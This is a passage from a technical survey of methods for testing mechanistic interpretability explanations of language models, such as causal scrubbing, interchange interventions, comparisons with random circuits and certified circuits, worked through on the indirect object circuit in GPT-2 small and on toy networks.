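An adversarial search should then maximise the incompleteness score. For a circuit of 26 heads, a greedy search that tries every remaining head at each step tests 351 subsets, which is feasible on a small model. It can still miss pairs of heads that matter only together, so the researcher should restart it from several random sets and let it remove heads from K as well as add them. The largest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so the researcher should remeasure the worst sets on prompts that the search did not use.

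It also helps to look for missing components separately on each kind of prompt. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 indirect object prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 in which someone hands over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. They counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the network gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Even so, an average over all 300 prompts would hide the difference.

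When the search finds a set K whose ablation leaves the network and the circuit performing differently, the sign of the difference indicates what to look for. If the network does better, it has a helpful component that the circuit lacks. If the circuit does better, it probably lacks something that works against the right answer, such as a negative head. The researcher can then path-patch every head outside the circuit while K stays ablated, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup heads. Each added head needs its own minimality test, because a circuit that keeps growing will eventually match the network by containing most of it.

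Some of the gap may come from the ablation. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation and suggest holding the normalisation factors at their original values or using path patching. If the gap disappears when those factors are held constant, rescaling caused it and no head is missing.

The report should give F(C \ K), F(M \ K) and their difference for the worst sets, and list the heads in each set and the components that the test never ablated. It should also give the worst score that the same search found for a simpler circuit, and the number of subsets tried. A small worst-case gap after ten random subsets is much weaker evidence than the same gap after several full searches.

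## Testing a whole explanation with causal scrubbing

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality all test which heads belong in a circuit. If someone swapped the descriptions of the S-inhibition heads and the duplicate token heads but kept the same list of heads, all three scores would stay the same. Wang and colleagues tested the roles in separate experiments, one class of heads at a time, but even together those experiments don't measure how much of the behaviour the whole explanation accounts for.

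In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where several of the circuit's discoverers worked, proposed a way to test the list and the roles together. *Causal Scrubbing* describes how to turn an explanation into a set of activation swaps that should preserve the behaviour if the explanation is right. The researcher makes all of those swaps in the same run and measures how much of the behaviour is left.

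### Writing the explanation as two graphs

A hypothesis in this method has three parts:

- **A graph of the network.** The researcher may rewrite the network in any form that gives the same output on every input in the data. For example, one node could be the output of a single head and another the sum of everything else in the residual stream.
- **An interpretation graph.** This is a smaller graph whose nodes compute readable features of the input, such as "the first number is above 3".
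- **A correspondence.** It pairs each node of the interpretation with one node of the network, and each edge between features must have a matching edge in the network.

A network node with no partner in the interpretation is one that, according to the hypothesis, doesn't matter for the behaviour.

The correspondence pairs nodes but doesn't specify how an activation encodes a feature, so the method tests only whether activations are interchangeable when the feature has the same value. The researcher may replace an important activation with its value on any other input for which the paired feature is the same, and an unimportant activation with its value on any input. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes these replacements as swapping activations that mean the same thing under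 the interpretation.

Resampling is a suitable test of the claim that a part is unimportant. People who make that claim usually mean that the part holds no information relevant to the task, and replacing its activation with one from a random input removes only that information.

The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the data. Its label is the right answer for this run.
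2. For each important node that feeds the output, draw a new input on which that node's feature has the same value as on the reference input.
3. Draw one more input at random, and use it for all the unimportant nodes that feed the output.
4. Treat each important node in the same way, with its newly drawn input as the reference, and continue back to the raw input.
5. Calculate the activations forwards from these inputs and score the output against the label from step 1.
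6. Repeat many times and average the scores.

Unimportant nodes that feed the same node share one random input. If each had its own, the result would depend on how finely the researcher had divided the network. A layer treated as one node would get one random input, while the same layer split into eight heads would get eight.

The algorithm visits each node once for every path from that node to the output, so in the worst case the number of visits grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

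### Is either number above 3?

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a small network that receives three numbers and must output whether at least one of the first two is above 3. Components A, B and C each read the numbers, and D combines their outputs. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, D outputs "yes" if either check succeeds, and C is irrelevant.

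Suppose the data consist of two inputs from their example, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), plus (1, 2, 9), (2, 7, 1) and (0, 3, 5). The right answers, in order, are yes, yes, no, yes and no. One run might go as follows, with (5, 6, 7) as the reference input.

| Component | What the new input must share | Input drawn | What the component reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Either number above 3: yes | (8, 0, 4) | The outputs of A, B and C below |
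| A | First number above 3: yes, as in (8, 0, 4) | (5, 6, 7) | 5, with the other two numbers from (1, 2, 9) |
| B | Second number above 3: no, as in (8, 0, 4) | (1, 2, 9) | 2, with the other two numbers from (2, 7, 1) |
| C | Nothing | (0, 3, 5) | All of (0, 3, 5) |

If the hypothesis is right, A detects a number above 3, B doesn't, and D answers "yes". This is the correct answer for (5, 6, 7), even though the run used five different inputs.

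Now suppose that A actually checks whether the first number is above 6. The network still answers all five inputs correctly, because B handles (5, 6, 7), and ablating C still changes nothing. A faithfulness test would therefore give the false explanation a perfect score. In the scrubbed run above, however, A receives 5, neither A nor B detects anything, and the network wrongly answers "no". Over all the possible draws, the scrubbed network is wrong 10% of the time. Scrubbing detects the error because it separates A's response to (5, 6, 7) from B's response to the same input, which otherwise hides the error.

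This depends on the data containing a first number between 4 and 6. If (9, 6, 7) replaces (5, 6, 7), the first numbers are 9, 8, 1, 2 and 0, and "above 3" and "above 6" are true of the same inputs. Both hypotheses then permit the same swaps, so the false one scores 100%. Adding more data with the same gap would not change this.

The made-up translation model from Lee and colleagues has this problem because every swap between two doctors in its data is a swap between two men. The indirect object task has it too, since scrubbing on a single template can't show whether the S-inhibition heads pass on an order or a distance.

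A more detailed hypothesis can sometimes separate features that coincide in the data. Suppose A read the third number, and in the data this number was above 3 exactly when the first was. A hypothesis that described only A's output would pass. If the hypothesis also specified that A reads only the first number, scrubbing would give A a third number from another input, and this would expose the error.

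### Balanced brackets

The researchers first applied the method to a small transformer, with three layers of two heads each, that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It gets 99.99% of random strings right. The researchers had already worked out an explanation of the network by other means.

A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and no bracket closes before it has been opened. The string "())(" passes the first test and fails the second. According to the researchers, the network divides the work in this way:

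- **Claim 1.** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the two counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening bracket. Head 2.1 checks the nesting depth, reading from right to left.
- **Claim 2.** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the position of the first bracket, where an earlier head, 0.0, has written the proportion of opening brackets in the whole string.
- **Claim 3.** Head 2.1 reads every position, and each position indicates whether the nesting depth is negative there.

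They measured loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the strings. They converted it to a percentage with

recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

where L_model is the loss of the intact network and L_shuffled is its loss after they randomly reassign its answers to other strings. The table shows the results. The row for a constant guess uses the same formula on a program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% probability that it is balanced, which is the proportion of balanced strings in the data.

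| What the researchers ran | Loss | Recovered | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Claim 1 without the check on the first bracket | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

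The score falls as the claims get more specific, because each added detail permits more swaps. The full hypothesis combines up to 51 different strings in one run. Head 2.1 accounts for 42 of them, because it gets a separate string for each position. That head detects a single failure at any position, so one misleading position can make it classify a balanced string as unbalanced.

The full hypothesis recovers 72%, yet its loss is higher than that of a constant guess that ignores the input. This is possible because the loss at the zero point of the scale is so high. The intact network is extremely confident, and after shuffling it is confidently wrong on 39% of the strings, with a loss of about 11 on each. A cautious constant guess never has a loss above 1.35 on any string. If the constant guess were the zero point instead, claim 1 would score 48%, claims 1 and 2 together 8%, and all three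 −113%.

The researchers chose shuffling because they wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses, and someone with no explanation would have to treat its answers as unrelated to its inputs. When the comparison with a constant guess came up in the comments, they agreed that it should have been in the table. They also defended the result, arguing that a scrubbed network stays as confident as the original, so its mistakes are penalized heavily. They expected that adjusting only its confidence would make it do much better than the constant guess. The scrubbed network's accuracy of 82%, against 74% for the constant guess, supports this, but it is still far below the original network's 99.99%.

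Differences in score between hypotheses are more informative than single scores. Adding the check on the first bracket raised claim 1's score from 88% to 93%, which is good evidence for that check, but it was impossible to tell from the 88% alone that something was missing. The researchers also replaced head 0.0's output on the paths to heads 1.0 and 2.0 with its output on a random string, as if it didn't matter. The network still recovered 84%, against 88% under claim 2, so most of the 88% is not evidence for claim 2.

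### Induction heads

The researchers' second application was to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Other researchers had linked these heads to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The network had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, and it was scored on web text at words where this kind of copying often helps.

The percentages for the induction heads are shares of a loss gap of 0.053. The intact network's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text from the one given to the rest of the network. The percentages for the bracket network use a different scale, so the two sets can't be compared.

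In the simple account, an induction head's query comes from the current token and its value from the token it copies. Its key comes from a previous token head, which records at each position which token came before. The researchers tested these three routes separately and then together, and revised the account four times.

| Account | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
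| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the first-layer heads at the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Matches on the last three tokens instead of one | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Treats three first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token as if they attended to the token itself | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds some exceptions to what the previous token head attends to, for instance after quotation marks | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

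The researchers report 86% as their main result. In every row the joint score is close to the product of the other three (for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36), which suggests that the errors on the three routes compound. Testing only the values would have made the simple account look nearly complete.

Matching on three tokens makes sense for a network that copies text, because a longer match is better evidence that the pattern will continue. Some of the other additions describe quirks of this network. For example, the previous token head skips over an apostrophe that takes up two tokens, and any explanation that leaves this out scores lower.

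This experiment also tested less than the method allows. The researchers defined each feature only as "whatever this part holds", so they made only the second kind of swap. The 86% therefore measures how well they identified the routes that information takes, without testing what the heads compute along the way.

### The indirect object circuit under scrubbing

Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later applied causal scrubbing to the indirect object circuit and reported the result in a comment. He kept the circuit's heads on the original prompt, separately for keys, queries, values and positions as in the published diagram, and ran everything else on a prompt with the same template but random names.

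When he let all the MLP layers keep their normal input, as Wang and colleagues had done, the logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original. A stricter version still let information reach the earlier parts of the circuit by any route, but inside the circuit it counted only the direct connections between heads. The logit difference then fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original. The published faithfulness score was 87%.

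The results varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 2.13 in both experiments. He used 100 samples, so the standard error of each average is about 0.21, too small to explain the gap. But if the values are roughly normally distributed, the network preferred the wrong name on about a fifth of the prompts in the first experiment and a third in the second. The intact network does so on fewer than 1%.

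Variengien gives two reasons for the gap between 50% and 87%. Resampling does more damage than averaging in this case. Scrubbing also keeps individual paths, whereas the original test kept whole heads, so a name mover could still use the induction heads' output by routes not in the diagram. Later evidence supports the first reason better than the second. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* also found a much lower score under resampling, but Miller and colleagues found that the score went up when they ablated edges instead of nodes. Their test didn't separate whole paths, as scrubbing does, so the second reason could still explain part of the gap.

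He concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the task, but that many other paths also matter and nobody knows how to describe them briefly. The result made him think less of the explanation, though not enough to seriously question the paper's claims. Like the induction experiments, these runs tested only the paths, so also testing the claims about what each class of heads does could lower the score further.

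### False explanations with good scores

Redwood Research states that a hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing and still be importantly wrong. This can happen because features coincide, or because networks often suppress their own heuristics, as the negative name movers suppress the copying of names.

Suppose a copying circuit adds 4 to a logit difference and a restraining circuit subtracts 1, leaving 3. A researcher's hypothesis omits the restraining circuit and explains only three quarters of the copying. In the scrubbed network, the copying contributes 3, and the restraining heads now run on random prompts, so they mostly lower the logits of irrelevant names. The scrubbed network therefore recovers the full logit difference of 3, and the researcher has no reason to look for the missing quarter of the copying or for the restraining circuit.

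Scrubbing can also improve a network's performance by breaking up correlated errors. Suppose two components each add an error of +1 or −1, always with the same sign, so the total error is always 2 in size. If the hypothesis lets the researcher draw their inputs separately, the errors cancel half the time, and the loss may fall even though the hypothesis omits a real connection. Something like this happened with the bracket network. An early version of claims 1 and 3 recovered 77%. When the researchers specified in more detail how the network computes what head 2.1 reads, which should only have made the test harder, the score rose to 84%. They concluded that the improvement was not justified.

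In other cases the method can't run the test that a researcher wants:

- It only swaps activations when the feature is exactly equal. If a component holds a continuous quantity, a researcher would like to swap inputs on which it is approximately equal, and the method refuses. Redwood Research call it inconsistent to be so strict about swaps and then accept a hypothesis that recovers less than 100%. They had experimented with a version that makes some swaps more probable than others, but had not solved its conceptual problems.
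- It needs a second input with the same feature. Web text probably contains only one passage with a particular first name at tokens 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at three other places, so there is nothing to swap it with. A researcher who can generate such passages avoids this.

Because researchers can rewrite the network's graph, they can also produce explanations that are perfectly accurate but uninformative. If a network never makes a mistake, for example, its loss is zero on every input, so a researcher could replace the whole computation of the loss with the constant zero. Causal scrubbing checks whether a given interpretation is accurate, but people still have to judge whether it explains anything.

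In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs whose true mechanism they knew. It correctly identified true hypotheses and could measure how wrong a false one was, but they also found limitations. One weakness raised in the discussion is that the method compares average losses. If the intact network has a loss of 0.1 on every input, and the scrubbed one has a loss of 0 on half of them and 0.2 on the rest, the averages are equal even though the networks behave differently. Comparing the losses input by input would reveal this, and researchers at Redwood had started to do so.

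Redwood Research propose adding an adversary to deal with overlooked mechanisms. The adversary, a second person or a search program, may make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score the most. In the copying circuit example, the adversary would add the restraining heads to the hypothesis. Those heads would then receive prompts with the right name again and subtract their 1, lowering the score from 3 out of 3 to 2 out of 3. The person defending the explanation must then account for the restraint or accept the lower score.

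An adversary can't distinguish two features that agree on every input in the dataset. If the first numbers are 9, 8, 1, 2 and 0, no refinement can make A's check for "above 6" behave differently from a check for "above 3". Telling them apart takes a new input, such as one whose first number is 5.

### Why few researchers adopted it

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote in the comments on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret after a few months was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. If the scores had been around 95%, he would have been inclined to accept the explanations as basically correct. At the levels the team found, he couldn't tell whether an explanation was mostly right but missing some small factors, or too incomplete to be useful. He wanted to judge explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail.

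In a later review he still considered the scoring method by far the most reasonable one available, and thought the team could not have got a single number for a whole explanation from anything simpler. He thought its main contribution was negative results. It showed that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had described, and it gave mediocre results on the indirect object task. These results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later, and he was glad they did.

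He gave three reasons why few others had adopted the method. It is moderately annoying to implement. It makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to get it working. He also thought researchers in the field don't care much about checking whether their explanations are faithful, and said his team had failed to persuade many people that a low score means an explanation is wrong in an important way.

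Lawrence Chan, a co-author, replied that there had been some successful uses, mostly on very small networks. He had written his own version to check published explanations of how networks learn modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability challenges, in which contestants had to work out what a small network computes. Chan agreed with Shlegeris that the persistently low scores partly explained the slow uptake. A different commenter liked the idea but worried that it was too strict a standard for calling something a circuit.

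Chan's examples are evidence against the idea that scrubbing gives every explanation a low score because it breaks the network. Explanations of modular arithmetic passed, and so did the true hypotheses for Scheurer and colleagues' artificial graphs. The low score for the indirect object circuit is therefore more likely to reflect gaps in the explanation, although small networks may tolerate swaps better than GPT-2 does. These few cases are far from enough to support Shlegeris's further claim that nobody will produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy size.

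### Interchange interventions

Researchers at Stanford developed a similar test from the theory of causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model accurately simplifies a more detailed one. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) extend that theory and use it to describe many interpretability methods, including path patching and causal scrubbing. They want a precise standard to keep researchers from accepting plausible but untested explanations of networks. They point out that neural networks are unusually well suited to such a standard because researchers can measure and change every part of them exactly.

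Their central tool is the interchange intervention, which makes matching swaps in a program and a network. *MIB* used it to test how language models add. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the program's and the network's outputs agree.

In the toy case, a researcher could run the network on (8, 0, 4) but replace A's output with its output on (1, 2, 9). Neither check then succeeds, so the program's answer changes from "yes" to "no", and the network's should too. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because the first number is above 3 in only one of the two inputs. It makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, and it compares the network's output with the true label instead of the program's output.

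If A really checks for "above 6", the interchange test detects that too. Each of the five inputs can supply A's output to a run on any of the five, so there are 25 swaps. The network and the program give different outputs on the three swaps that insert A's response to (5, 6, 7) into a run where the second number is 3 or less, so the accuracy is 88%. If the data contains (9, 6, 7) instead of (5, 6, 7), the accuracy is 100% and the false hypothesis passes this test too.

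The two tests differ more in what they do with the rest of the network.

| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Donor inputs | Must agree on the feature | May disagree |
| Number of swaps in one run | All that the hypothesis permits | One variable, or several that the researcher chooses |
| Parts outside the hypothesis | Run on random inputs | Stay on the original input |
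| Expected output | Unchanged | Whatever the program gives after the same swap |
| Can miss | A false role for a part that the network ignores | Information in parts that the chosen swaps leave alone |
| Both can miss | Features that coincide in the data | Features that coincide in the data |

Suppose that C duplicates B, so that the network answers "yes" if A, B or C succeeds. A researcher who still believes that C is irrelevant and swaps only A gets perfect agreement, because B and C both receive the original input and match each other. Swapping B would expose the duplicate, and so would scrubbing, which gives C a random input and makes the network answer wrongly in 16% of runs.

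Causal scrubbing can miss the opposite error, in which a hypothesis gives a role to a part that the network ignores. Suppose that the network ignores C, but a researcher believes that C works out the full answer and that D relies on it whenever A and B disagree. Scrubbing always gives C an input with the same answer, and changing C's input doesn't affect the network's output anyway, so the hypothesis scores 100%. An interchange test can reveal the error. The researcher runs the network on (8, 0, 4), where A and B disagree, and inserts C's output on (1, 2, 9). If the hypothesis were right, the answer would switch to "no", but the network still answers "yes".

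A reader of Redwood Research's post asked whether scrubbing could also include swaps that ought to change the behaviour. One author thought this might be a good idea but warned that such swaps can put the network in a state no real input produces, so a correct explanation of its normal workings might fail the test. Scrubbing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Each node receives a realistic combination of the features in the hypothesis, but the activations that carry them come from different inputs, and the other information in those activations may never occur together in a real input.

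Early versions of the Stanford method swapped one variable at a time. The newer version can swap several at once, which makes it more like causal scrubbing. But scrubbing still derives its swaps from the hypothesis, while in an interchange test the researcher chooses them. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers must also decide which pairings of program and network to test, and may miss the real structure if they choose badly. Having a computer search for the pairing avoids this problem, but if the pairing can be arbitrarily complicated, the search can make almost any algorithm fit.

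Anyone who has written a hypothesis precisely enough for an interchange test or causal scrubbing can run both with little extra work. For the indirect object circuit, Wang and colleagues' donor prompts with inverted names and positions already serve as an interchange test of the S-inhibition heads. The matching scrubbing test would give the S-inhibition heads, the name movers and the duplicate token heads each a different prompt with the same order of names and the same repeated position, and check on each prompt whether the network still prefers "Mary".

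## Comparing a circuit with chance

Wang and colleagues' 26 heads reproduce 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, but that number is hard to judge without knowing how much an arbitrary set of components would reproduce. The simplest rival hypothesis is that the result is nothing special. The circuit may do no better than a random subgraph of the same size, or the method may produce equally good explanations for a network that has learned nothing.

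### A test with random circuits

Suppose that a network has a logit difference of 3.5 and a candidate circuit of 200 edges scores 3.0, so the faithfulness gap is 0.5. A researcher draws 19 random circuits of 200 edges and scores them with the same prompts and the same ablation. One of them has a gap of 0.4, and the others have gaps between 0.8 and 3.7. The candidate therefore ranks second out of 20. If it were just another random draw, every rank would be equally likely, and it would come first or second with a probability of 2/20, or 0.10. In general,

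p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random circuits and k is the number that do at least as well as the candidate. A p-value of 0.10 isn't low enough to reject chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. Suppose that the researcher then draws 100 new random circuits, and three of them do at least as well as the candidate. The p-value is now 4/101, or about 0.04.

A stricter null hypothesis is that the candidate beats at most 90% of all random circuits. The candidate beat 97 of the 100 sampled circuits. If the true share were 90%, the probability of 97 or more wins would be only 0.008, so the researcher can claim that the candidate beats more than 90%. But if the true share were 95%, that probability would be 0.26, so the data don't support a claim of more than 95%.

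These p-values don't account for how the researcher found the candidate. Suppose that one random circuit in 100 would do at least as well. A search that tries 500 random circuits and keeps the best has a 99% chance of finding one that good. Scoring the winner on new prompts corrects for luck with particular prompts, but the test still compares the best of 500 circuits with individual random circuits. It would be fairer to compare the winner with the best circuit that the same search finds in a network with random weights.

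Even a very low p-value does not rule out the serious rivals. Two explanations that attribute different algorithms to the same 26 heads get the same score, rank and p-value, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Rivals made of different components can also do better than chance. For example, Wang and colleagues' naive circuit would rank at least as high as the full one against the same random circuits, because its faithfulness gap is smaller.

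### Six circuits tested

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the comparison with chance into a set of statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were in compiled transformers like the ones Miller and colleagues used. One of these reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of tokens that are "x". The other four were the indirect object circuit, a GPT-2 small circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, an induction circuit in a two-layer model, and the circuit for Python documentation.

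Three of the tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the full network on about half of the prompts, within 10 percentage points. Rejecting it means that the circuit and the network are not equivalent.
- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that the network's score on a prompt is statistically independent of its score after the researchers knock out the circuit. Rejecting it means that the remaining components still hold information about the task.
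- **Minimality.** The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. Many repetitions show how much edges that presumably don't matter change the score. The null hypothesis for each edge of the circuit is that removing it has a larger effect than more than 90% of these removals. Rejecting it means that the edge is unnecessary.

A circuit passes each of these tests if the researchers fail to reject the null hypothesis. (The caption of the published results table has this the wrong way round.)

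| Circuit | Equivalence: share of prompts on which the circuit beats the network | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass (identical scores) | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (p = 0.67) | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
| Later year | Fail (7%) | Fail (p < 0.001) | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail (10%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Unclear |

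The last result is unclear. The main text describes the documentation circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that only the induction and compiled circuits passed and that fewer than half of the documentation circuit's edges could be distinguished from the random ones.

Shi and colleagues also removed edges from the circuits one at a time, starting with those that mattered least. They report that the indirect object circuit could lose up to about 20% of its edges with little effect on faithfulness, while the later-year circuit could lose about half. The indirect object circuit's faithfulness went up and down as they removed more edges, which they attribute to complexities such as the negative name movers.

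When a circuit passes a test by failing to reject the null hypothesis, a small experiment makes passing easier. A circuit that beats the network on 5 of 20 prompts gets a p-value of 0.13 on the equivalence test and passes. One that beats it on 25 of 100, the same share, gets a p-value of about 0.001 and fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

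The tests can pass a bad circuit for other reasons. The equivalence test counts how often each of the two scores is higher but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit whose score is far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. The independence test detects only whether the two scores vary together. If the rest of the network, without the circuit, had a logit difference of exactly 3 on every prompt, it would still be doing the task, but the circuit would pass because a constant is independent of everything.

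Testing minimality one edge at a time misses parts that cancel out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. One component outputs x₂ and two others both output x₁. The circuit combines them with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of the values are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, so each looks necessary, even though removing both copies of x₁ together changes nothing.

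### The choice of random circuits

In two further tests, Shi and colleagues compared the four circuits from trained models with random circuits instead of an ideal. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until it had the required number of edges. They scored faithfulness by the squared difference between the circuit and the network on each prompt, so errors in opposite directions could not cancel out. A circuit had to beat significantly more than 90% of the random ones, which with 100 draws means beating at least 96.

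The indirect object and later-year circuits did better than random circuits containing up to 90% of the network's edges, and the induction and documentation circuits did better than random circuits containing 30%. This is good evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds. If a random circuit includes each edge independently with probability 0.9, the chance that it contains all of a given set of 100 edges is about 1 in 38,000. Almost every random circuit of that size is therefore missing an important edge, and a candidate can beat it by including the most important edges, even if it leaves out others that the network uses.

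The meaning of a rejection depends on which random circuits the test uses. Heads in late layers usually have larger direct effects on the logits, so a circuit could beat random circuits of its size just because more of its heads are late. A researcher can rule this out by drawing as many random heads from each layer as the circuit has there. Rejecting chance would then show that the choice of heads within each layer matters.

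Shi and colleagues' other test measured whether knocking out a candidate circuit did more damage than knocking out a random one. All four candidates passed when the random circuits came from the edges outside the candidate, but the documentation circuit failed when they came from the whole network.

They then made the random circuits larger and found that knocking out the whole network did less damage than knocking out only the indirect object circuit or only the later-year circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, but not when they set them to zero. In the indirect object task, the likely reason is that the altered prompt contains neither of the original names. If every activation comes from that prompt, the network has little preference between "Mary" and "John". If only the circuit's activations do, the remaining components, including some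 that suppress the right name, can push the score below zero and further from its original value. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain where activity seemed to follow the emotions in the pictures. They had tested very many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system with no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation.

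Some comparisons with chance use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing. Researchers then reset BERT's weights at random 100 times and trained probes on each version. At no layer were the results for the trained model statistically distinguishable from those for the random versions, although the later layers showed a trend in the trained model's favor. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the trained model beat the random versions only in the middle layers.

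The trained network may still use sentiment and grammar despite these results. Much of this information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers, so a comparison with guessing credits the network with information that was already in its input. The researchers also tried to predict the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so this network had learned something about geography beyond what was in the input vectors.

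A probe detects what a network's activations contain, while a circuit is a claim about what the network uses, so probing experiments are only indirect evidence about circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites more direct evidence from toy models, where exhaustive searches found many incompatible explanations, including for random networks.

GPT-2 small with random weights shouldn't prefer "Mary" to "John" on average, so a circuit in it has no average preference to reproduce. The random network's logit difference still varies from prompt to prompt, and a search can look for a subgraph that reproduces this variation. If it finds one as small and as accurate as the circuit in the trained network, the trained circuit's accuracy is no evidence of a learned mechanism. A researcher can also randomise only one layer, or use a checkpoint from early in training. If a circuit scores equally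 well in an early checkpoint that can't yet do the task, it probably doesn't explain how the trained network does it.

The researchers call this kind of correction a low bar, and propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Before estimating anything, someone has to choose a set of questions about the network, the kinds of explanation to allow, and a measure of error. For example, a question could be "what does the network output if head 9.9 gets its value from another prompt?", and the allowed explanations could be all subgraphs. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error,

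L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. Faithfulness is the special case in which the only question is what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Because researchers estimate L from a limited sample, they should report how much the chosen circuit changes when they resample the prompts, and what score the same method gets on random networks. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21.

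They also respond to people who think better methods will fix these failures. The researchers answer that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on how complex a probe can be, were statistical remedies introduced one at a time. Others think that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the task is to find it. The researchers don't dispute this, but point out that the evidence must then single out that algorithm. A preference for simple explanations can help, but it can't choose between two equally simple ones.

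A fourth group would treat explanations as descriptive statistics, without any causal claims. That doesn't cover statements like "this head copies the name", which predict the result of an intervention. A final group requires only that an explanation be useful, but a benchmark of usefulness also needs a comparison with chance. The researchers exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

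### What a certified circuit guarantees

Two recent methods offer proofs about circuits rather than p-values. The first, *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), deals with searches that return a different circuit when a few of the prompts change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues delete each prompt with a fixed probability, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge or neuron enters the certified circuit only if they can establish with 99.9% confidence that the search selects it in more than a share τ of all such subsets. They leave out components on which the runs disagree.

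The certificate covers a number r of changed prompts. Suppose that the deletion probability is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. If someone replaces one prompt, the new prompt appears in only 40% of the subsets, so the share that include the component can fall by at most 0.40, from above 0.95 to above 0.55. If someone replaces two, at least one of them appears in 64% of the subsets, and the share could fall to 0.31. The majority is therefore safe for one change but not for two. In general, r is

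log(1.5 − τ) / log(deletion probability), rounded down.

Within this radius, the formula guarantees only that most subsets would still include each component of the certified circuit, although Anani and colleagues state their theorem as if the circuit itself could not change. A component included in a share of 0.55 of the subsets would fall below the threshold of 0.95, so a new run on the edited prompts could leave it out.

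The reported radii go up to 59. With τ at 0.95, a radius of 59 requires deleting about 99% of the prompts, so each search would use only about 10 prompts out of 1,000.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit chose the right name every time with 13% of the network's edges, while the same search without certification needed 30%. This is a real improvement, though Anani and colleagues tuned the deletion probability and τ for each language task and reported results for the best setting.

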